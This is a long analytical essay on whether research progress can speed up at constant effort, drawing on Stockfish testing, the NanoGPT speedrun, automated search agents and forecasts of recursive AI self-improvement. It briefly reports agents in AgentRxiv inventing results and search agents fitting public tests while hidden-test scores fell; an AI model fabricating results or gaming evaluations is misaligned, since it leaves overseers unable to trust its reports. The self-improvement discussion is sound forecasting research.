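They measured effort in these four fields by the number of paper authors, which leaves out computing power. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) examined two computer-vision tasks and found that producing new ideas depended notably more on capital, such as computers, than it does in US science and engineering generally. If computing power grew faster than the number of authors, the true r for computer vision is lower than 1.4.

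Forethought starts from this 1.4 and raises it, because the figure leaves out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. Its estimate is about 1 to 4, which it lowers to between 0.5 and 2 for research with fixed hardware. The lower range is more relevant here, since constant effort also means fixed hardware. If λ is 1, this range implies that φ is between −1 and 0.5. The reduction for fixed hardware is a reasonable judgement, but nobody has measured how large it should be.

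### Two million small changes to a chess program

If developers test two million small changes to a chess program at a constant daily rate, does the second million improve the program more than the first? The records of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, come closer to answering this than any other data on software. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, so Erdil and colleagues could measure effort by the number of tests per day.

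The number of tests rose and fell enough between 2013 and 2024 to estimate the two exponents separately. The best fit gives λ = 0.39 (standard error 0.08) and φ = 0.52 (standard error 0.07). Doubling the number of tests made progress only 31% faster, while doubling the program's efficiency made later progress 44% faster with the same number of tests. If the program started out very weak, these estimates imply that the second million tests would add about 3.3 times as much efficiency as the first.

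This is the best evidence from software that yearly gains can rise at constant effort, but the result depends on the scale used to measure progress. Erdil and colleagues calculated efficiency from Elo ratings, treating 100 extra points as equivalent to a computer twice as fast. Measured in rating points, progress slows at constant effort. The program gains about 210 points each time the total number of tests doubles, so the third and fourth million tests together add only as much as the second million.

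The estimate has other weaknesses. Volunteers may run more tests when new ideas look promising, so the number of tests may be partly a result of progress. The record also contains one large jump in 2020, when developers added a neural network to judge positions, an idea that drew on years of research outside the project.

Stockfish also shows how misleading it can be to divide one growth rate by another. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing them gives an r of 2.4, three times the better estimate of 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues got an r of about 1 for AI research this way, so their figure could be off by a similar factor.

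### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has to predict text to a fixed standard, and every record attempt runs on eight chips of the same type. Anyone can copy the current best code and improve it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, examined the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

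In a follow-up that July, METR (2026) looked at how much work the records had taken. From January 2025 on, a typical record cut the time by about the same percentage. Answers from two prolific contributors implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each submission, and the effort per record seemed roughly stable, though METR called these estimates very speculative. The result surprised METR, which had expected improvements to take more work over time.

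If an hour of work keeps producing the same percentage gain, φ is about 1, which is the exponential version of Yudkowsky's claim. A 1% gain in speed adds about 0.013 runs per hour when a run takes 45 minutes, and about 0.42 when it takes 1.43 minutes. Lenski's bacteria also faced one unchanging task, but their progress slowed severely.

The early records probably cost less for each 1% speedup. At METR's estimate of $2,500 in human labour per 1%, the whole 31-fold speedup would have cost about $860,000. But METR estimated the total human effort at $250,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. If that covers the whole contest, the early gains must have cost far less than $2,500 per 1%. So the percentage gain per hour seems to have fallen at first and then held steady.

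That would fit how the contest developed. The first 20 records mostly applied published methods. Only one introduced an invention, a method called Muon for adjusting a model during training, which companies later used in much larger models. A third of the later records introduced inventions. Over the whole contest, imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas another 3 times, and inventions another 1.6 times.

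Most of the speedup therefore relied on work not counted in the contributors' hours. Record 12, for example, made training 30% faster largely by switching to a newly released software library. The people who wrote that library were also searching for improvements, and their numbers were growing. Without the rest of AI research, progress in the contest might have slowed long ago.

The contributors' tools improved as well. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and others may have had AI help that went uncredited. Failed attempts aren't public, so we can't calculate a success rate. The contributors METR interviewed were among the most successful, and someone who spent a month without finding anything would have given a less encouraging figure.

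It is also uncertain how far the result applies to larger models. METR cites two analyses that start from the original training of GPT-2 in 2019. Both find that the number of calculations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small models and well below their estimate for the largest ones.

### More experiments on the same chips

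A faster training method also makes the next experiment faster. The baker doesn't get this advantage, because a better loaf takes just as long to bake. If a training run on eight chips takes 45 minutes, researchers can test 32 ideas a day on those chips, and cutting the run to 1.43 minutes raises that to about 1,000.

Whether this counts as constant effort depends on whether we hold fixed the people and chips or the number of tests. With the same people and chips, the speedrun's percentage gains per hour of work have held roughly steady since January 2025. But if contributors used the time they saved to run more tests, each test must now bring a smaller percentage gain than before. METR doesn't report how many tests contributors ran. Training times vary by chance, so confirming a small improvement takes many runs, and contributors must have spent some of the saved time on these repeats.

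Forethought expects AI research to continue at a good pace even if the amount of hardware stops growing, helped by experiments that need less computing power. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments that once needed a data centre. So far, AI companies have used much of their efficiency gains to train more capable models. Their largest training runs have kept using more computing power, and so have experiments at that scale.

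## Do automated search programs speed up when they keep what they find?

The contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun kept getting new tools and ideas from outside, so their effort was never quite constant. An automated search program allows a much more controlled test. Researchers can use the same language model throughout, fix the number of attempts, and save the results for later attempts to use. They can then repeat the run without the saved results and compare the two, which nobody can do with evolution or the chip industry.

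Some designs keep the searcher the same, and others change it. If a fixed model has a growing library of results, only the library changes. Other systems use an agent, a language model that works through a task by itself with tools such as a code editor, and let it rewrite the code it runs on. When it improves its editor, it also gets better at making the next improvement. Developers can also retrain a model on its own finds, which changes the model. Rewriting and retraining are both forms of recursion, so only the fixed model with a library tests the claim that progress can speed up at constant search effort.

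A library also improves what a fixed model proposes, because the model reads earlier results before each attempt. The improvement comes from the library, since the same model would make worse proposals if the library were empty.

Search programs reused their discoveries before today's agents existed. DreamCoder (2021) wrote small programs to solve puzzles and turned the code fragments those programs had in common into new building blocks. It also trained a neural network on its solutions, which improved its searcher. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft, saved the programs that worked and reused them in later tasks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists Voyager among systems whose agents don't rewrite their own improvement process.

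### How one attempt leads to the next

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a typical loop. AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's agent for improving computer programs. A user gives it a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any new program automatically. Each attempt then has four steps:

1. The agent picks a program to change from its database, along with a few other earlier programs for inspiration.
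2. It puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores, and a language model proposes an edit.
3. It applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the new program.
4. If the result is promising, it adds the new program to the database, where later attempts can find it.

To measure what the database contributes, Novikov and colleagues also ran a version that gave the model the same starting program every time. They compared the two versions on finding faster ways to multiply matrices and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The full version did clearly better on both with the same computing budget, averaged over three runs. This is good evidence that the database improves the final result. One set of changes to a matrix program took 15 mutations to evolve, and a model that always starts from the original program would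 have to make them all at once.

The gains seem to have shrunk over time, though. For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a series of search programs, each with a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. The early programs made large gains from simple starting points, while the later ones fine-tuned solutions that were already close to the best possible.

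The effort people put into using AlphaEvolve also varies. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which goals and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The number of automated attempts doesn't include this work.

How a search program uses what it keeps also matters. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its full method with a simpler evolutionary search on packing 26 circles into a square. Both could build on earlier programs, but the simpler search needed more than twice as many evaluations to reach the same result.

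### Forty papers from one automated lab

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, ran the most informative comparison. They set up an automated laboratory whose agents read papers, run experiments and write up the results. The lab looked for better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to solve the 500 maths problems in the MATH-500 test. It wrote 40 papers in a row. Before each one, its agents read five papers from the public literature and five of the lab's own.

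GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems at the start and 78.2% with the best method the lab found. Three more runs averaged 77.4%. When the agents couldn't read the lab's earlier papers, accuracy levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8%, with hardly any gains after about ten papers. Access to the earlier papers very probably raised the final result. Chance can easily shift a score on 500 problems by two points, but this gap is about four, and the extra runs support it. The best method also helped on other tests, for example raising the score on US medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%, so the lab hadn't merely fitted its prompts to MATH-500.

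Progress still slowed as the store grew. The lab took 23 papers to reach 76.2%, a gain of about 0.26 points per paper, and gained only about 0.12 points per paper over the remaining 17. The share of wrong answers also fell more slowly in relative terms, by about 1% per paper up to the 23rd and about half that afterwards. Schmidgall and Moor write that performance accelerated as accuracy approached 75%, but those gains were only about a point each and could be due to chance.

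So the library kept the lab's progress from nearly stopping, but it didn't make it accelerate. The library may also have contained errors, because the agents sometimes invented results, and Schmidgall and Moor had to check the code by hand before reporting an accuracy.

In another run, three labs worked at once and could read one another's papers. They reached 76.2% after seven papers and 79.8% by the end. If that means seven papers per lab, the three had written about 21 in total, almost as many as the single lab needed, and most of the speedup came from tripling the amount of searching. Running three labs also tripled the cost, from $92 to $280.

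### An agent that improves its own tools

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) combined a growing archive with an agent that rewrites its own code. The language model that made the changes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from the archive and had it add a feature to itself. The system then tested the new agent on programming tasks and archived it if it could still edit code. Useful features included a more precise editing tool and a way to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

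One comparison run had no archive, so each agent could only change the latest working version of itself. This run made very little progress because one bad change made later improvements harder. In another run, the archive kept growing, but the original agent made every change. This is the constant-effort case, since neither the model nor its tools improved. It improved in the early rounds, but the gains quickly tapered off.

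This is evidence that an archive alone was not enough to sustain progress, let alone speed it up. Only the system that also improved its searcher kept making progress. However, a run took about two weeks, which makes the experiment slow to repeat. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that scores better on programming tasks is better at changing itself.

The archive did keep useful failures. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents, much like the harmful mutation that digital organisms needed before they could evolve EQU. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. This comes close to measuring the slope around an agent, because it depends on what one can build from that agent.

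### Gains per attempt over long runs

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simple search program called autoresearch. According to VentureBeat, an agent changes the training script for a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes, and keeps the change only if the model predicts text better. In one night it made 126 attempts and lowered the prediction error from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Fortune (2026) reported that in a two-day run it made 700 attempts and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster.

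That is a hit rate of about 3%. In another run the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, or about 11%, according to Garry's List. The runs may have used different standards, so these figures don't show a trend. Karpathy also warned that some gains from one session didn't recur in the next, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. The improvements clearly added up, but we would need the timing and size of each one to know whether progress sped up.

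Logs from another system, AutoSOTA, do show how gains changed. In *Rehearse* (2026), 70% of the changes that agents proposed in the first two rounds improved the score, by 3.6% on average. From the sixth round on, only 43% did, by an average of 0.3%. The expected gain per attempt, which is the success rate times the average improvement, thus fell roughly twentyfold, from about 2.5% to 0.13%. Most of this fall came from smaller improvements rather than from more failures.

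*AlphaLab* (2026) reports a similar pattern in writing code for graphics chips, training language models and forecasting traffic. The best result improved rapidly over the first 10 to 15 experiments and was usually within 5% of its final value after 25 to 30.

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, followed a much longer search. Over 27 days, agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran 10,469 experiments on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. Before proposing new experiments, they saw a ranking of the best earlier results and a summary of recent failures. The chance that the next experiment would set a record fell in proportion to

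t^(−0.34)

where t is the number of experiments so far. With ten times as many experiments behind them, the agents' chance of setting a record was a bit less than half as high. For the baker who tries random recipes, it would be a tenth as high. The total number of records therefore grew as t^0.66. If that total is the stock, φ is about −0.5, so finding records got harder, though much more slowly than in a random search.

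Even this may be too favourable. Four software bugs distorted the results, and scores jumped each time people fixed one, which added records that didn't come from the search. Li also measured the pace on only one task and seems to be connected to the project that makes the software used in the experiments.

The agents combined earlier finds. For example, they joined three models that extract information from images and video, a combination nobody had included as an option in the original search. But the best of more than 50 variants ranked only tenth.

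A search can also make many attempts while using little of what it has stored. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 attempts each, using four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. In a typical run, only six edits separated the best program from the starting program on mathematical problems, and only four on programming-contest problems. Most attempts did not lead to a better program, and they call the usual pattern "jackpot-then-flat". They also cite work by Gideoni and others showing that simple methods can match elaborate evolutionary ones.

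Retraining the model may not prevent a slowdown either. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes an agent that learns from its experiments which kinds of edits tend to help. The agent was still finding improvements after a week, but with diminishing returns.

### Why the runs level off

Each of these searches works on a fixed task, so the easy improvements run out as the library grows. Many scores also have a maximum, such as 100% on MATH-500, and prompting alone probably can't get GPT-4o mini that high.

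A limit on the score can't explain every plateau, though. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that independent runs of the same agent on the same task level off at substantially different scores, and that the gaps remain after much more computing. The weaker runs must have leveled off below the highest achievable score.

Search agents seem to stop making progress because their ideas lose variety. They tend to keep refining the ideas they chose early on, staying in what *Fork-and-Flush* calls "idea basins". A method that made them explore more widely also improved their results. A record of past results can also narrow a search. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a single agent with a permanent working memory stuck to early choices, favored approaches that had worked before, and avoided risks after bold attempts had failed.

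New ideas from outside the search can help. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compares an evolutionary search that uses only the model's own knowledge with one that also looks up research literature. On a task about predicting the properties of molecules, the search without literature raised the score only from 0.791 to 0.797 and found its best program in the first generation. The search with literature reached 0.815 and found its best program in the fifth generation. As in the speedrun, though, the progress of a search that imports ideas also depends on effort spent outside it.

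Another limit is a language model's context, the amount of text it can take into account at once. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents' gains typically levelled off after about nine hours, probably because they lost track of their work as the record got longer. They then used a growing share of their computing power for retries, debugging and experiments much like earlier ones.

An agent could look up only the relevant parts of the record instead of reading all of it, but it has to find them. AgentRxiv ranks papers by how similar their text is to the agent's query. An agent that reads five papers sees an eighth of a library of 40, but a thousandth of a library of 5,000. A search by similarity may also miss useful ideas from other subjects, and new combinations often depend on such ideas.

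A search can repeat earlier work if it doesn't use its record of past attempts. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code that agents added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. This happened in nearly every run. Some of those lines may have been worth restoring, but the finding suggests that agents often repeated themselves instead of building on what they had learned.

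Finally, a score can rise without real progress. On programming-contest problems, Pelleriti and colleagues compared the public scores that guided each search with scores on hidden tests. On one problem, a system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. If agents fit their programs to the public tests in this way, the store fills with poor starting points for real improvements.

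### What would settle the question?

None of these experiments can show whether a growing library would speed up a search if problems stayed equally hard. The task is fixed, so as the library grows, the best solution found so far also gets closer to the best possible one. The slowdown could mean that the library helps very little, or that it helps a lot but not enough to make up for easy improvements running out. Lenski's experiment with bacteria has the same problem.

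A better test would give the agent new problems throughout the run. Researchers could write 1,000 problems in advance, put them in random order, and allow the same number of attempts and the same computing power for each. Reading the library would have to count towards that budget. The model and its tools would stay fixed, and the agent would have no access to new outside literature. If its success rate rose from 10% on the first 200 problems to 20% on the last 200, easier problems would be an unlikely explanation because the order was random.

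The problems should come from an unfamiliar domain, such as a newly invented programming language. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human work, so 40 more papers on prompting add little to the knowledge available to it. Even strong feedback might be undetectable when that knowledge grows so little. In a new domain, the library could grow from almost nothing, as it did in Arthur and Polak's circuit simulation.

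Researchers would also need runs without a library and runs in which the library stops growing after, say, 200 problems. If the agent did as well with the frozen library as with a growing one, the early finds would have given a one-off gain, whereas a widening lead for the growing library would mean that later additions were helping too. The researchers should record every failed attempt and the size of each success, because the agent could succeed more often but improve less each time. They should also choose problems hard enough that the agent solves few at first, so that its success rate has room to rise.

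This would be affordable. A paper in AgentRxiv cost about $3 to produce. At that price, thirty runs of 1,000 attempts each, ten with a growing library, ten with a frozen one and ten with none, would cost about $93,000. If each of the 1,000 problems needed 20 attempts, the cost would rise to almost $1.9 million, though attempting many problems could cost much less than producing a whole research paper.

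## What does the argument add to forecasts of AI progress?

The automated search programs slowed down while the model running the search stayed fixed. AI companies use each new model to help build the next one, so their search effort rises as their stock of methods grows. Forecasts of this recursion still depend on the slope, which determines how much the extra effort achieves.

### The growth equation with recursion

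If search effort, E, can vary, the growth equation becomes

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^φ

Suppose AI systems do all the research and A is the efficiency of their software. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord explains how recent economic models treat this case. They set the amount of AI labour equal to computing power, C, times A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C·A in place of E gives

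dA/dt = c · C^λ · A^(φ+λ)

With C constant, this is the equation for a fixed team with exponent φ + λ instead of φ, so percentage growth rises if φ + λ > 1. When φ < 1, this is equivalent to λ/(1−φ) > 1, which is the condition r > 1.

When φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, a constant human staff adds more to the stock each year, but the stock's percentage growth falls. If AI does the research, the exponent is φ + λ = 1.1 and percentage growth rises. The table compares these two cases with a third in which AI does the research but φ is only 0.3. All three stocks start at 1 and initially grow by 0.1 a year.

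| Who does the research | φ | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant human staff | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | 25 |
| AI systems | 0.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 58 | 357 |
| AI systems | 0.5 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 9.8 million |

The last two rows differ only in the slope, φ. With either value, a fixed human team would produce slower than exponential growth. But once AI does the research, percentage growth falls if φ is 0.3 and rises if it is 0.5. The slope can therefore determine whether recursion produces an explosion, even when it is too weak to produce one by itself.

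If λ is at most 1, r can exceed 1 only when φ is positive, which is the weakest version of Yudkowsky's claim. So in this model, AI researchers can't produce faster-than-exponential growth unless that version is true.

However, the model may understate the feedback. Ord points out that better software in the model only adds more researchers of the same quality, so it describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. If AI systems also became smarter, effort could grow faster than efficiency, and even a negative φ might not prevent an explosion.

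Progress can be rapid even when the feedback is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number, similar to k in Fermi's reactor, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify one another when this number is above 1. More productive research speeds up progress without necessarily changing the number. In the growth equation, doubling c halves the time to reach any level in the table but doesn't change the exponent. A system can also pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. The two AI rows in the table are still close after ten years, at 2.6 and 2.9.

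### Do harder ideas cancel the feedback?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He concedes that AI systems would cope with the burden of knowledge better than people do. But he argues that they would still run out of easy discoveries, because fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He adds that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

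That is true, but research effort compounds over the same cycles. With φ = 0.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency divides the percentage progress from a given effort by 3.2. The same gain gives the company ten times as much AI labour, which multiplies the pace of research by 4.0 if λ is 0.6. Percentage growth is therefore about 26% faster. With φ = 0.3, the progress from a given effort is divided by 5.0 instead, and growth slows by about a fifth.

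Forethought makes this reply using historical data, weighing diminishing returns against the growing supply of AI researchers. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. This is the claim that r is above 1, and the available estimates support it only weakly.

Thorstad's main example from computing, Moore's law, supports this reply surprisingly well. Progress per chip researcher fell 18-fold, but the number of transistors rose so much that φ was still about 0.8. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the effort going into chip design, a λ just above 0.2 would have been enough for percentage growth to rise. For crops, however, most estimates of φ are below −2, so extra researchers couldn't make up for the decline however well they divided the work. Falling research productivity in other fields doesn't settle the question for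 AI, because the size of the decline matters.

Thorstad has a better argument against assuming that a favourable φ will last. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing. Chalmers thought Turing's design ability was only slightly greater than an average person's, but that this was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He accepts that returns may be constant or rising in a young field, but expects them to fall later.

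Any estimate of φ for AI research has the same problem, because it covers a limited range and forecasters apply it far beyond that range. Other algorithms give some reason for caution. Forethought cites a study of how well many classes of algorithms handled very large problems over several decades. Nearly half had barely improved in efficiency, while about a quarter had doubled it every year or faster. However, an eventual slowdown doesn't rule out a large acceleration first, since φ could stay high for several tenfold gains in efficiency and then fall.

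A separate objection is that bottlenecks could limit how much AI research speeds up. If researchers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Forethought identifies two likely bottlenecks: a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. It expects better algorithms to ease both, but they would help less with questions that researchers can answer only by training very large models.

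Thorstad's argument from performance is weaker. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in areas including chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But linear gains in chess or Go ratings can equally be described as exponential on a different scale. Whether such gains count as slow depends on what they are used for. For recursive self-improvement, the useful measure is how much each gain adds to research.

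### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate this directly. Their condition for growth that speeds up by itself has the same form as φ + λ > 1, but it replaces λ with the strength of the feedback through more capable AI systems.

Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equal increase in training compute would, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also set r at about 1. For the process to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would then have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point with continuous compounding. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

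Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to see whether AI has come close to this threshold. The index rose by 16 points between the two models. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent Anthropic survey, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what is needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People's tasks are also only part of research, so total research effort rises by less than their productivity does. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

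The gain per point averages 9%, but it could have risen recently. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight would be worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured the gains in enough detail to check.

The result also depends heavily on the slope. If λ is 0.5, an r of 1 means φ is 0.5. Raising φ to 0.75 would double r and lower the threshold to just under 8% per point, so even the existing estimate of 9% would be enough. Lowering φ to 0 would halve r and raise the threshold to about 31%. Since estimates of r vary at least this much, we can't use the calculation to determine how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration.

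Two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if percentage growth did start to rise, it might not rise for long. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI can improve only one of two necessary algorithms. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency is given by

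1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ are both 2, so A is 1. If AI systems improve the second algorithm a thousandfold and the first stays the same, A rises only to just under 2. Progress speeds up while the second algorithm accounts for much of the computation, and then it stalls. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

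AI agents may so far have found mostly the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. A new kind of searcher could therefore bring a burst of progress without making the remaining improvements easier to find.

### More AI effort at the laboratories

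AI companies have published figures on how much their own models speed up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that wrote short pieces of code for engineers to copy gave way to coding agents that can write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

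OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows that the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, the median researcher would spend about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days.

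These figures are good evidence that AI companies are putting much more AI effort into research, but not that the slope has become steeper. Suppose a company triples its research effort and its yearly gain in efficiency rises from threefold to fourfold. Its progress has sped up, but the percentage growth from each unit of effort has fallen by more than half. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, because much of it may go into experiments that fail.

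In Anthropic's tests of its models' judgement, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This is evidence that the models have become better searchers, which also counts as greater search effort.

Rising AI use can make the feedback look stronger than it is. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort triples each year, partly because they didn't know how much companies spend on AI researchers. If effort is now growing faster than that without a matching rise in algorithmic progress, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15% per point.

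### Could longer tasks get easier to reach?

Some forecasts also assume that progress on METR's time horizon gets easier even before AI does much of the research. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% completes half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour.

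Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used this measure for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They tried to forecast when a company would have an AI system that could do any coding task its best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and an estimated doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought the horizon would have to reach ten years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

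Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, and a 10% chance that doublings would take longer and longer. Jurkovic's probabilities were 40%, 50% and 10%. Both added the speedup from AI research separately, so the 10% reduction is an assumption about how quickly the remaining abilities get easier to acquire.

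If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. The total time for n doublings is

4 + 4·0.9 + 4·0.9² + … = 40·(1 − 0.9^n) months

Ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40, and twenty take 35 months instead of 80. The total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings are added, so the horizon would become infinite at 40 months. In the growth equation, with the horizon as A, this corresponds to a φ of about 1.15, which is stronger feedback than almost any of the estimates from technology imply. The limit is also sensitive to the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the limit would be 80 months.

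Lifland and Jurkovic's first main reason was that horizons had recently grown faster. Their second was that someone who can already plan a month of work may need few new skills to plan two months, whereas going from one day to two may require more.

The pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the percentage by which each subsequent doubling time shrinks. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months and a 10% reduction, it comes after 45 months, whether the starting horizon is a nanosecond or a year. One Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026. titotal also objected that the original forecast treated the 10% reduction as certain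 and gave no good reason for choosing it.

titotal doubted the argument about skills as well. On the 10% assumption, going from a one-month to a two-month horizon takes only about 60% as long as going from one day to two. But an amateur with tutorials might finish a week-long job, while a year-long one usually requires years of experience. Language models also have far more examples of short tasks to learn from. This is a reasonable objection, though it is no better tested than the argument it opposes.

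The most useful part of the critique fits two curves to METR's data. Both grow faster than exponentially and match the past almost equally well, but one reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months. Eleven data points were too few to show which curve was right.

Lifland and his co-authors conceded some of this in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. titotal had found an error that made their model overstate how much AI assistance speeds up research. Correcting it made Lifland's median date nine months later. This and other corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. They agreed that several curves could fit the data, but they now thought they should have given even more weight to doublings that get easier.

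They argued that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that a trend can reach infinity with a finite amount of progress only if it grows faster than exponentially. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so a system that gets better at these would improve at many long tasks at once. They limited both arguments to horizons measured in human time and didn't expect every measure of AI capability to grow this way.

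The first argument depends on how one scores the tasks. METR counts how often a model succeeds, without requiring it to do better than people. Models and people could both fail at very long tasks, so a model could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon. Even if the horizon will eventually become infinite, doubling times might not start to shrink until the horizon is far longer than the forecast requires.

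A horizon can also grow faster because of the scale used to measure it. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If that chance is 10%, the model completes half of the tasks that take 6.6 hours, and if it is 1%, half of those that take 69 hours. If engineers cut the chance from 10% by one percentage point each month, the horizon grows by 12% in the first month, doubles in the ninth and becomes infinite in the tenth. Real systems will keep making some mistakes, but a similar effect could make doublings easier over a limited range. This supports the claim about horizons but makes it less significant, since easier doublings need not mean that AI research itself is getting easier.

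The second argument seems stronger, because general skills plausibly help with many kinds of long task. But we can't infer from it whether each doubling should take 10% or 2% less time than the last, or when the speedup should begin.

The forecasters' dates also depend on how much AI speeds up research. AI Futures Project's later model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, largely because it predicts a smaller speedup before then.

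### What METR's horizons can show

When Lifland and Jurkovic wrote their forecast, METR's figures gave a doubling time for time horizons of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, but 3.5 months from 2024 on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Horizons have grown faster in recent years, but these figures measure growth per month rather than per unit of effort.

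A rough calculation shows what a change in the slope might look like. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves every year. Their combined effect then doubles about 3.8 times a year. Each doubling of the horizon takes about 2.2 of those doublings if the horizon doubles every 7 months, and about 1.1 if it doubles every 3.5 months. If the inputs grew at the same rate throughout, horizons became about twice as easy to extend. But companies may have increased their inputs faster after 2024, and they also began training models specifically to work as agents. METR noted that this training could have brought a one-off gain from easy improvements. A single shift to a shorter doubling time isn't evidence that each later doubling will be faster than the one before.

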